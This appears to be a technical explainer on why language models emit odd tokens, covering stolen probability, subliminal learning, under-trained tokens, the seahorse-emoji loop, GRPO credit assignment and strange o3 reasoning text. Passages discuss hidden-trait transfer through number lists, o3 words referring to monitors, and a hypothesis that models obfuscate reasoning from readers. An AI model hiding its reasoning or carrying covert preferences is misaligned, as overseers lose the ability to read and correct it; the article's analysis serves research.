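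$$z_5 = \tfrac{3}{8}z_1 + \tfrac{3}{8}z_2 + \tfrac{1}{8}z_3 + \tfrac{1}{8}z_4$$

An average can't be larger than every number that goes into it, so at least one corner always scores at least as high as the fifth token. The fifth token's probability is highest, at about 22%, when $h$ is near $(0.28, 0.28)$, and even there two of the corners have 29% each. Making $h$ longer in that direction raises the probability of those two corners and lowers that of the fifth token.

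The convex hull of the output vectors is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. Demeter and colleagues proved that if a word's vector lies inside the hull, then in any context the model gives a higher probability to at least one word whose vector is on the hull. They call this stolen probability. In their example, "the United States of America", the last word should be almost certain, but if the vector for "America" lies inside the hull, the model can never give it a probability above one half.

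To measure this effect, they trained small recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, on Wikipedia text. In a network with 100-dimensional vectors, they classified 5,205 words as interior. For the 500 interior words that reached the highest probabilities anywhere in the training text, the maximum probability averaged 0.018%. Simple counts of three-word sequences gave such words an average maximum of 15.6%. The network's average maximum for the top 500 words outside the interior group was 89.2%.

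The hull can't explain all of that gap. A word that can't rank first is limited to a probability of one half, which is far above 0.018%. Interior words also tend to have short output vectors, which keeps their logits small. When Demeter and colleagues compared words with vectors of similar length in a different network, the average maximum probability was 1.4% for interior words and 4.1% for the others. Computing the exact hull took too long above ten dimensions, so their division of words into these two groups is approximate.

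The problem has little effect on the training loss. In that second network, mixing in three-word counts wherever an interior word was likely cut the perplexity on interior words in new text from 645.6 to 306.7, but perplexity on the new text as a whole fell only from 67.4 to 67.0.

A point is less likely to fall inside the hull when there are more dimensions, and current models have thousands. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) cites a finding by Grivas and colleagues that the problem rarely occurs in modern transformers. It also checked two models and found no word that could never rank first. Stolen probability is therefore an unlikely cause of strange text today, though a related problem arises when the right token is missing.

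### Owls and the number 087

The most discussed case of one token raising the probability of an unrelated one comes from work on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that has nothing to do with that trait. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a "teacher" model that preferred owls wrote lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too, but only if it had the same base model as the teacher.

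In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) proposed that the softmax bottleneck is partly responsible. With more tokens than dimensions, some output vectors have to share directions. Tokens that share a direction become "entangled", so raising the probability of one also raises the other's. On this account, an instruction to love owls makes "owl" more probable and numbers such as "087" slightly more probable. Those numbers then appear a little too often in the teacher's lists. The student learns to give them a higher probability, which makes "owl" more probable too.

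To find the linked numbers, they told Qwen-2.5 7B to love an animal, asked for its favourite animal, and looked far down the list of candidate answers for the most probable number. Then they tried the link in reverse, without any training. Telling the model that it loved the number 087 moved "owl" from 1% into the five most likely answers. Telling it that it loved 23 raised "cat" from 1% to 90%. These prompts worked for 12 of 18 animals, compared with 7 for the original fine-tuning, and the two methods often succeeded and failed on the same animals. For most animals, the linked numbers were also more common in that animal's training lists than in the other animals' lists.

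The jump for "cat" is 6.8 nats, about half of what would raise a one-in-a-million token to an even chance. We would expect only 0.9 nats from accidental crowding, so either the output vectors are far from random or something earlier in the network contributes to the jump. The prompting experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the number passes through every layer before it affects the answer. The effect is much weaker in the other direction, from animal to number. A model made to favour owls still gives "087" so little probability that it would hardly ever appear in a single reply, but the effect matters for training because the teacher writes around 30,000 numbers.

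*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) separates four things that people may mean by a link between an animal and a number:

- the two rise and fall together in the model's outputs
- their output vectors point in similar directions
- the animal answer can be read from a temporary hidden state
- that hidden state actually controls the answer

Evidence for one of these doesn't establish the others, and the prompts that Zur and colleagues used test only the first. A more basic difficulty is that Qwen models split numbers into single digits, so "087" is three tokens and has no single output vector that could be entangled with anything. When *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* pooled numbers of different lengths in two Qwen models, the association appeared to change sign, but the reversal disappeared in comparisons between numbers of the same length.

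Zur and colleagues tested a defence against the effect. If improbable tokens carry the signal, excluding them while the teacher writes should stop it. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, allowing only tokens with a probability above 5% reduced the success rate for owls from 60% to about 28%. The researchers accept that improbable tokens contribute to the effect but don't fully explain it.

Schrodi and colleagues conclude in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that subliminal learning needs neither a general entanglement between tokens nor a leak of the teacher's logits. They trace it to divergence tokens, which occur at the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would have written different tokens. For example, an owl-loving teacher might continue a list with 4 where a cat-loving one would write 7. That digit carries information about which teacher wrote the list, even if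 4 has no special tie to owls anywhere else. They also found that training one early layer of the student was enough to pass on a preference, which is hard to explain if the effect comes only from the output vectors. Rewording the prompts mostly suppressed the transfer.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) likewise found the effect noisy and very sensitive to context. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The student could pick up the preference when the two models' prompts shared only the chat template, and training without the template stopped this. If the effect came from a fixed overlap between the vectors for "owl" and some number, it should not depend on the template.

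Output vectors can still carry a preference in the right set-up. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) set the overlap between vectors by hand and found that it predicted how much of a hidden preference would leak. So someone can deliberately create entanglement through the output layer, but the evidence that it produced the original owl preference is weak.

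### Tokens that training never used

A vocabulary can also contain tokens that the model has hardly ever seen. Developers first build the tokenizer from one collection of text, giving frequent strings their own tokens. They then train the model on a collection that may be quite different. If a string was common in the first collection but absent from the second, the model never sees its token during training.

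A famous defective token is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that had its own token in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins described it in a 2023 blog post, *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. When they asked a GPT-3 model to repeat the string, it output "distribute".

The gradient shows what happens to the output vector of such a token. At a training position with hidden state $h$ and real next token $y$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $u_v$ is

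$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_v} = (p_v - \mathbf{1}[v=y])\,h$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[v=y]$ is 1 for the real next token and 0 for all the others. Training therefore pulls the output vector of the real token towards $h$ and pushes every other one away, in proportion to its probability. A token that never occurs in the training text never gets the pull. With a learning rate of $\eta$, all that happens to it at each position is

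$$\Delta u_v = -\eta\, p_v\, h$$

Training moves the output vectors of any two unused tokens, $a$ and $b$, in much the same direction, away from the hidden states that ordinary text produces. Each step changes the difference between their vectors by $-\eta(p_a-p_b)h$. If $a$ has the higher logit at some position, it also has the higher probability, so the step lowers its logit by more. Training therefore narrows the gap between their logits in every context that appears in the training data.

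Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step and so gradually removes the differences left by the random starting values. If each step removes one part in 100,000, less than 1% of the original difference remains after 500,000 steps. The push weakens as $p_v$ falls, but common training algorithms such as Adam rescale each weight's steps according to its recent gradients, so a weak push can still move a vector a long way.

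This derivation covers only the output side of the "SolidGoldMagikarp" failure. Each token also has an input vector, which the network uses when the token is in the context. Some models use the same vector for input and output, and in the others an unused token's input vector gets no gradient. A request to repeat the string therefore gives the network an input it never learned to process. To comply, the model must also give a high logit to a token whose logit training has only pushed down. The model answered with "distribute", a normal token, instead of the defective one in the request.

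The drift also lets researchers look for such tokens without access to the training data. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, automated the search. Most tokenizers reserve some tokens that never occur in ordinary text, and the output vectors of these tokens show where unused tokens end up. Other tokens with output vectors close to these may also be undertrained. Researchers can check a candidate by prompting the model to repeat it, since repeating a well-trained token is about the easiest task for a language model. A low probability for the repeated token supports this, but doesn't show whether the problem is in the input or the output vector.

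Land and Bartolo found under-trained tokens in a wide range of models, and larger vocabularies leave room for more of them. When a reserved placeholder interrupts the text, as it did in ZAYA1-8B's reasoning, the model may have simply sampled a low-probability token, but the derivation suggests another possible cause. The output vectors of unused tokens have all drifted away from ordinary hidden states, so an unusual hidden state pointing the opposite way from ordinary ones would raise the logits of the whole group. If this happened, recomputing the logits would show every reserved token rising at the same position.

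### An emoji that doesn't exist

Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every emoji, has no seahorse emoji. In 2025, users discovered that asking ChatGPT for one could produce a long series of wrong emojis and apologies. Tangermann's *ChatGPT Goes Completely Haywire* quotes a reply in which ChatGPT began with "Yes" and a tropical fish, then listed other animals. It presented a unicorn as the official seahorse, retracted that and offered a dragon. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 also began with "Yes", then produced a unicorn and a wave.

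In *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025), the AI researcher Theia Vogel used the logit lens to follow the answer through the layers. *The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) reports that the late layers contained something that functioned like "seahorse" plus "emoji". Brian Huang, quoted in Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* (2025), explains that to produce an emoji, the network has to build a hidden state similar to that emoji's output vector, and in practice it does this by combining the subject with the idea of an emoji. For a horse or a fish, the combination matches a real output vector. For a seahorse no such vector exists, so the output layer selects the token whose vector is closest.

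A toy version with three dimensions, for "sea", "horse" and "emoji", shows where the probability goes. Let the hidden state be $(3,3,3)$:

| Token | Output vector | Logit | Probability if a seahorse emoji existed | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seahorse emoji | (1, 1, 1) | 9 | 90.5% | – |
| Horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 6 | 4.5% | 47.6% |
| Fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 6 | 4.5% | 47.6% |
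| The word "horse" | (0, 1, 0) | 3 | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| The word "sea" | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 0.2% | 2.4% |

The horse emoji's logit stays at 6, but its log-odds rise by about 3 nats because its strongest competitor is missing and the softmax probabilities must still sum to 100%. The final distribution contains no sign that the horse emoji is a substitute.

The transcripts establish the wrong emojis, and Vogel's reading is direct evidence of what the late hidden states would have predicted. It is natural to infer that those states are a sum of separate parts and that the sum brings up the fish or the horse, but this evidence doesn't show it. Testing the inference would require changing the hidden state, for example by removing the "sea" part to see whether horses replace fish. Northeastern University's course notes on the logit lens include an exercise in which students design experiments of this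 kind for any such observation, including one to rule out an artefact of tokenisation.

Many tokenizers build at least some emojis out of several tokens, although the phrase "closest token" assumes that each emoji is one token. In UTF-8, the usual encoding for Unicode text, the emojis for a horse's face, a tropical fish and a dragon share their first three bytes and differ only in the fourth. If a tokenizer splits them there, the model first produces the part shared by a block of animal emojis, and only the last token determines which of the animals in the table appears. A model with byte tokens could also spell out an emoji that has no token of its own, but its training text used no sequence of bytes for a seahorse emoji.

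The failure starts with a false statement about the world, "Yes, there is a seahorse emoji", so Spicker's explanation can't be right as it stands. Spicker argues that the model's knowledge of the world is correct in this case and only its output vocabulary falls short, so more factual training wouldn't help. But heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* found that Google's Gemini and Meta AI answered correctly, and so did Google's AI Mode when Tangermann tried it. Their vocabularies have no seahorse emoji either, but they don't need one to answer "No". The false "Yes" probably comes from the training data, since many people are sure they remember the emoji, but nobody has traced it.

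Explaining the corrections takes a further step. Once the horse emoji is in the context, the model processes it like any other horse. The text now announces a seahorse but shows a horse, so a remark like "no, that's a horse" is a sensible continuation. But the correction doesn't withdraw the claim that a seahorse emoji exists, so the next words are likely to announce the real one. The model then reaches the same kind of hidden state, again with no seahorse emoji to output. Each failed attempt also adds another example of the pattern to the context, which may help keep the loop going, much as earlier copies of a repeated sentence make further copies more likely. This explanation fits the transcripts well, but it is based only on reading them and has not been tested by intervening on the model.

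A model in this loop writes a slightly different line each time, unlike a model stuck on one syllable, and any of those lines can end the loop. ChatGPT eventually gave heise the right answer and suggested combining existing emojis. In *can you type the seahorse emoji*, a poll of several models by the company Opper, Claude Opus 4.5 answered "Yes", produced a horse and then a squid, then said that Unicode has no seahorse and asked to change its vote.

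## How reinforcement learning makes an odd word common

Developers use reinforcement learning to change a model's habits. They have the model write responses, score them, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. An odd word can become common if it appears often enough in high-scoring responses, even if the developers didn't intend to encourage it.

### The same credit for every token

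Developers train many reasoning models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. For each prompt, the model samples a group of rollouts, which are complete responses, and a checker gives each one a reward $R_i$. The advantage of a rollout is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in the rollout. *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the broadcast rule.

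In the simple case where each context has its own logits, sampling token $o$ in a rollout changes the logit of every token $v$ by

$$\Delta z_v = \eta A_i\,(\mathbf{1}[v=o] - p_v)$$

The policy-gradient update is the pretraining update applied to the model's own output instead of human text and multiplied by the advantage. A positive advantage raises the sampled token's logit and lowers the logits of the other tokens, and a negative advantage does the reverse.

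Suppose four of eight rollouts get the right answer, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. The unrelated word "lantern" appears once in three of the successes and once in one failure. If it was improbable each time, the three successes push its probability up and the failure pushes it down, for a net +2.

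If a word is unrelated to reward, such splits are due to chance. When four of the eight rollouts contain the word, there is a 24% chance of a split of 3–1 or better in its favour, and the same chance of one against it. Over many groups, the pushes roughly cancel. A word keeps gaining probability only if it is consistently more common in rewarded rollouts, for whatever reason.

The word's probability also grows faster as it rises, because the model has to sample a word before training can reward it. If the word has probability $p$ in some context, and rollouts that use it there have an average advantage of $a$, its logit there rises by $\eta p a$ per sample on average, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. In this simple model, going from one in a million to one in 100,000 takes about nine tenths of the time the word needs to become common. Real networks share weights between contexts, so the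 timing will differ, but an odd word could plausibly become more frequent for a long time before anyone notices it.

In the formula from Tan and colleagues, a penalty for departing from the original model limits the gain in log-odds to the difference in reward divided by $\beta$. Some developers now omit this penalty, which Meta found unnecessary for *CWM*. Without it, the objective sets no fixed limit on how far the log-odds of a consistently rewarded word can rise.

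### Nonsense in a correct answer

If only one rollout in a group of eight succeeds, its advantage is $\sqrt{7}$, or 2.65. Lou and colleagues show a rollout with this advantage, from a four-billion-parameter Qwen model working on a triangle problem. The response began with a needless table and broken formulas, followed by some Korean and the word "Daisy", then restated the problem and gave the right answer. The broadcast rule would give the nonsense the same credit as the solution, though the remedy Lou and colleagues propose gives it less. Meta's variant of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so with rewards of 1 and −1 and rollouts of equal length, it would give a lone success an advantage of 1.75.

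Lou and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 mark local mistakes in a smaller Qwen model's rewarded rollouts to see how common such errors were. Over the first 50 updates, the marked mistakes contained between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens per checkpoint. These are raw counts, not rates, and they include wrong calculations as well as stray words.

Their remedy reduces the positive credit of tokens that are unusually improbable for their context. With the default settings, the reduction starts when

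$$p < 0.01\,e^{-H}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's prediction at that point. Where the model is almost certain what comes next, a one-in-a-million token keeps only about a tenth of its credit. Across four models, average scores on eight benchmarks were 2.2 to 3.2 points higher than with ordinary GRPO. Reducing the credit of randomly chosen tokens by the same amount did not help, so it apparently matters which tokens lose credit. But the benchmarks measure accuracy, which is only indirect evidence about how often strange text appears.

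### Tokens that move against their rollout

The net +2 for "lantern" comes from adding its four appearances as if they all changed a single number. In a real model, they occur in different contexts, and the update to each one affects the others. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, measured the log-probability of every token before and after single GRPO steps on maths problems. Nearly half the tokens moved in the opposite direction from their rollout's advantage. Successful and failed rollouts had very similar shares of rising and falling tokens.

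Their explanation starts from an approximation for the change in one token's log-probability:

$$\Delta \ln p_j \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\Big(A_j \lVert g_j \rVert^2 + \sum_{k \neq j} A_k\, g_j \cdot g_k\Big)$$

$N$ is the number of tokens in the batch, and $g_j$ is the gradient of $\ln p_j$ with respect to the weights. The first term is the token's own advantage at work, and the sum is the effect of all the other tokens. For two appearances of the same token, the output layer's part of the dot product is

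$$g_j \cdot g_k \approx (h_j \cdot h_k)(1-p_j)(1-p_k)$$

A training update on one token usually has almost no effect on the probability of a different token. A token is therefore affected mainly by updates on other copies of itself, in contexts with similar hidden states, where the model gave both copies a low probability. An odd word fits this description well. The effect is scaled by two factors, each equal to one minus the probability of one copy. Their product is about 0.98 if both copies had a probability of 0.01, but 0.0001 if both had a probability of 0.99.

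Suppose the dot product between the hidden states of two different occurrences of "lantern" is half that of a hidden state with itself. The occurrence in the failed rollout gets −1 from its own advantage and +0.5 from each of the three occurrences in successful rollouts. The total is +0.5, so it becomes more probable even though its rollout failed. Each occurrence in a successful rollout gets +1.5.

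Cheng and colleagues tested the idea by leaving matching low-probability tokens out of an update. This made about 75% of the tokens they examined less probable than after the full update, compared with about 50% when they left out random tokens. The output-layer approximation predicted the direction of the full update for about 70% of tokens, so the arithmetic above is only a rough guide.

One proposed explanation is that words common to successes and failures cancel out, leaving the words specific to success. Training on successes alone mainly raised the probability of formatting tokens, while including failures shifted the increases towards words that carry the reasoning. This gives some protection against odd words, but not against a word that happens to increase the reward, and it may fail when nearly all the rollouts succeed or nearly all fail. In those conditions, the tokens that GRPO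 made more likely were barely more useful for reaching the right answer than the ones it made less likely, and sometimes less so.

### OpenAI's goblins

A verbal tic that was rewarded in training spread through several generations of ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the only source for the figures below. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

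This didn't seem especially alarming at the time. Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that they were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. That setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The setting's instructions were to act as a playful mentor who undercuts pretension, and the published part of them doesn't mention goblins.

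OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score outputs containing either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were or how much the scores differed, so readers can't calculate how many nats the reward supplied.

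The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but goblins also appeared without them. OpenAI found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion over training in both conditions. Tripling a rare word's probability adds about 1.1 nats to its log-odds whatever the starting point, so equal relative growth means the log-odds rose about equally. We would expect this if training had raised the word's logit in general, as Cheng and colleagues' results on copies of the same word would suggest, and not just for one persona. OpenAI published no measurements from inside the model that could test this.

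The tic also spread through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. Once rewarded responses contained the tic, new rollouts contained it more often, and model-written rollouts then went into the fine-tuning data. Training on these examples makes the words in them more likely, even without a reward. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate.

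OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins then fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never had a Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did.

OpenAI therefore instructed Codex not to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that the instruction was in a document OpenAI posted on GitHub. People noticed it before OpenAI had explained it, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. OpenAI's explanation includes a command for running Codex without the instruction.

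The company's account is plausible, but outsiders can't check it, and it doesn't describe a controlled experiment that trained the same model with and without the reward. The reward may have favoured playful writing in general, which often mentioned goblins, rather than the word itself. Either way, the word would have had a positive average advantage. The increase in GPT-5.5 doesn't show whether the old reward or the old examples were responsible, because its training may have included both.

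### Watching language mixing grow

With small open models, researchers can follow a habit from one checkpoint to the next. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, did this for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that another group had trained with GRPO. They gave each checkpoint a set of English maths problems and looked for responses that switched between English and Chinese:

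| Training step | Share of responses that mixed languages | Average score, mixed | Average score, one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 57.8% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | – |
| 2,400 | 100% | 0.688 | – |

Up to step 800, mixed responses scored higher, so GRPO would have given them a positive advantage on average. This would have made mixing more common even if the mixing itself didn't help. By step 1,200, the log-odds of a mixed response had risen by 2.9 nats.

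Li and colleagues write that mixed-language responses consistently scored higher, but at step 1,200 the single-language responses scored higher. That may be noise. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests that each checkpoint had 64 responses and that only nine were in a single language at step 1,200.

The starting model was also unusual, because two larger models that had likewise learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs mixed languages in none of their answers to English prompts. Li and colleagues also compared finished models and found the most mixing in some of those trained with rewards for correct answers. These models had usually received other kinds of training too, and Li and colleagues call their claim that such rewards promote mixing preliminary.

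### High temperatures and nonsense tokens

Other researchers set out to produce unreadable reasoning. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project from the autumn 2025 round of the SPAR research programme, trained small models with GRPO while varying the rollout sampling temperature.

Small changes in temperature can have a big effect on the tail. Suppose that at temperature 1, one token has nearly all the probability and 100,000 others are each a billionth as probable. Together, the others have 0.01% of the probability at temperature 1, 1.2% at 1.3 and 9% at 1.5. At 1.5, about one sampled token in eleven would be one of these improbable tokens, so even successful rollouts would contain many of them.

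In the experiments, training on grade-school maths problems at a temperature of 1.5 with a small entropy bonus led to more and more nonsense, while accuracy held steady or rose. One response correctly calculated how many weeks of babysitting would pay for an iPhone, but had fragments of code, emojis and text in several writing systems between the steps. When the researchers removed the bonus or lowered the temperature to 1.3, they saw little or no nonsense.

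On a larger set of maths problems, training at a sampling temperature of 1.5 made junk more probable. High-temperature sampling can put junk in the rollouts without any change to the weights, but this model still produced some nonsense when it later sampled at temperature 1. This happened without the entropy bonus, and the researchers aren't sure why. They suggest that the model may first have sharpened its predictions to cope with the high temperature, then slowly learned to work around the noise.

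Runs with different random seeds also arrived at some of the same tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate". If luck alone had decided which stray tokens got credit, each run should have arrived at different ones, so something in the shared starting model or the training set-up must favour these words. The researchers suggest checking how probable the words were before training, which they hadn't done.

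Another experiment rewarded the model for departing from its original distribution. The model often solved the problem in readable English and then repeated a pair of punctuation marks for hundreds of tokens, which is an easy way to earn that reward. At a sampling temperature of 0.3, models trained with this reward often stayed readable to the end. The reward alone was apparently not enough to produce nonsense, because training can only reinforce nonsense that the model samples.

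### Gibberish in long successful rollouts

Meta's developers saw something similar without trying to cause it. According to *CWM*, gibberish usually lowers the reward, so it becomes rarer early in reinforcement learning. It can increase again later, when training reinforces rollouts that succeeded despite containing gibberish. This happened especially in software-engineering tasks, where the model could take up to 128 turns and fill a context of 131,072 tokens before getting a single reward.

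Such accidents are likely in long rollouts. ZAYA1-8B's worst checkpoint produced an estimated one flagged token in every 80,000. At that rate, a rollout with 100,000 tokens generated by the model would have a 71% chance of containing at least one. If most successful rollouts and most failed ones contain gibberish, comparing them does little to discourage it.

Meta's solution was to discard every rollout containing a token that was both rare and very improbable. The developers report that this stopped the increase and worked better than detectors based on probability and position alone, but they give no figures. The filter discards failed rollouts as well as successful ones, so training neither rewards nor penalizes the gibberish in them. The filter also has to be applied early. Like Lou and colleagues' reduced credit, it targets improbable tokens, so neither method would catch a word like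 "goblin" once training had made it likely.

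## Why the reasoning text of some models turns strange

Training can also lead a model to use words in its reasoning that make little sense there. Users of o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025, normally see only a summary of its chain of thought. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, includes excerpts from the full text. Much of it is clipped but ordinary English, but in places o3 wrote phrases such as "we can glean disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", or repeated "vantage" and "disclaim" ten times or more. Its final answers remained readable.

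### The vocabulary of o3

An appendix to that study measures how unusual the vocabulary is by comparing each word's frequency in the reasoning text with its frequency in ordinary web text and looking for extreme outliers. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes this method and also uses it. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) reports that o3 used "marinade", one of the outliers, 8,344 times as often on science puzzles as normal text does, and 6,943 times as often on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

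A ratio of 8,344 is a difference of 9.0 nats in log probability. At that ratio, a word that occurs once in ten million words of web text would occur about once in every 1,200 words of o3's reasoning. This is an average over all contexts, so the word's probability may be far higher in the passages where it appears. The same few words recur, so they can't just be low-probability words sampled by chance. Something in o3's training must have made them likely.

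Other words look normal but have changed meaning. OpenAI compared checkpoints from the part of o3's reinforcement learning that was meant to improve its abilities. The words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare early on but became more frequent as training continued. They also increasingly referred to whatever might be monitoring or scoring the model, rather than to anything in the task. The researchers found these words only by reading many transcripts, whereas "disclaim" and "illusions" are easy to spot.

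"Redwood" is a similar case. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, and the model used "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI" across five tests. METR, which evaluates AI models, had noticed GPT-5 wrongly naming Redwood Research as the source of an evaluation. The model seems to use the word for almost anything connected with AI safety or testing, so the wrong name may not be a factual mistake.

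The repetitions and the changed meanings may come from different stages of training. A researcher who studied the transcripts later reported that strings like "disclaim disclaim illusions" were much rarer before o3's safety training, while words like "Redwood" were already common. If so, the most incoherent passages don't show what reinforcement learning on difficult problems does by itself. Outsiders have only a few published transcripts to check this against.

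Some of OpenAI's later models also produce strange reasoning text. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) notes that METR and Apollo Research have both observed incomprehensible snippets in the reasoning of OpenAI models. METR's excerpts from GPT-5 include "marinade", "illusions" and rows of dots. A commenter on 1a3orn's post found that the rows were nearly always 16 dots long. Apollo found that 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, about 34 times the share for GPT-5. Many of the non-Latin words fitted the meaning of the English sentences around them, and they were more common when the reasoning was stuck in a loop. Researchers didn't find o3's vocabulary in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120b, where anyone could have studied it by looking at the model's hidden states.

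### Six explanations

1a3orn proposes six possible causes, several of which could operate at once or at different points in training:

| Explanation | How the odd text arises | Effect of removing it | Another prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| More efficient language | Words take on new meanings that help the model solve problems | Large loss of accuracy | Word frequencies follow the same law as in human languages |
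| Accidental by-product | Training reinforces odd text that happened to accompany good reasoning | Little or no loss | The odd tokens have little causal effect on the others |
| Context refresh | Filler separates the model from a line of reasoning that was going nowhere | Some loss, or fewer successes over several attempts | Odd text comes in large blocks, and less often when the model can use tools |
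| Obfuscation | The model hides its reasoning from human readers | None stated | Odd text is more common on tests of alignment |
| Drift | Nothing keeps the language close to English | None stated | Penalising odd language costs no accuracy |
| Conflicting learned tendencies | Two learned habits interfere with each other | None stated | Odd text appears on unusual questions and doesn't increase much during training |

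GRPO gives the same credit to every token in a successful rollout, including tokens that didn't help, and this alone could produce strange text as a by-product of training. 1a3orn supports this explanation by pointing to o3's most repetitive passages, which hardly look like reasoning.

Context refresh would explain a different excerpt, in which o3 repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" many times, writes "Ok I'm going insane", then reconsiders and continues sensibly. It is less clear how filler would help, since attention heads can still attend to the old text. Yona and colleagues found that long runs of one word drew attention away from the rest of the context, but this took hundreds or thousands of copies in the models they tested, and o3's runs seem to be much shorter.

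o3 used "marinade" slightly more on science puzzles, where there was nothing to hide, which is evidence against obfuscation. 1a3orn also sees no way for training to teach concealment unless developers reward or penalise what the reasoning says. Conflicting tendencies don't easily explain the changed meanings either, since OpenAI saw the words with those meanings become steadily more common during training.

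As for drift, 1a3orn believes that penalising odd language does lower accuracy somewhat. DeepSeek reported a slight drop in performance when it rewarded its R1 model for sticking to one language. That isn't decisive, because adding any second goal to the reward could reduce performance on the first, even if mixing languages didn't help the model.

Removing the odd words wouldn't show whether a model had drifted into a dialect no better than English or developed a more efficient one, because it would delete reasoning in either case. A better test would be to translate the dialect into English and train the model on the translations. Accuracy should fall only if the dialect was better than English.

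The test based on word frequencies is also weak. In human languages, the frequency of the word with rank $r$ roughly follows the Zipf–Mandelbrot law,

$$f(r) \propto \frac{1}{(r+b)^a}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. 1a3orn expects a working language to follow it too, whereas filler need not. But random typing on a keyboard with a space bar also produces "words" with frequencies of about this form, so a good fit wouldn't show that the words mean anything.

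Attempts to produce an efficient private language have had little success so far. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes experiments that rewarded a seven-billion-parameter model for staying close to a token budget. When the researchers gradually lowered the budget, responses shrank to about 180 tokens but stayed generally legible, and accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. With a fixed budget of 50 tokens, the model mostly stopped doing useful calculations and just learned to hit the right length.

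Even real abbreviations may not save tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model with a penalty on length, and the model shortens words as it reasons. But in one informal check, it had shortened "Dog" to "Dg", which takes two tokens instead of one. A passage of its shorthand took 92 tokens, and the same passage in full words took 89. This looks more like imitation of human note-taking than a compressed code.

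### Fourteen models and a truncation test

Outsiders can't remove odd text from o3's reasoning, so Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, looked for illegible reasoning in models that show all of theirs. He gave 14 models questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science problems, without the usual multiple-choice options. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3 235B and six versions of Claude. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models trained on R1's outputs.

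A language model graded each chain of thought in pieces of about 5,000 characters, giving higher scores to less legible text. Every reasoning model tested except Claude sometimes reasoned illegibly, but all of them returned to legible text for the answer. Legibility was worst late in the reasoning and on harder questions.

One of R1's responses was about the products of a reaction with bromobenzene. It began clearly, and a passage with a score of 5 was mostly sensible but had the word "Sibelius" in the middle of a chemical name. Near the end, the response contained "Mom likes y'all base abstracts" and part of a Vietnamese phrase, followed by the answer.

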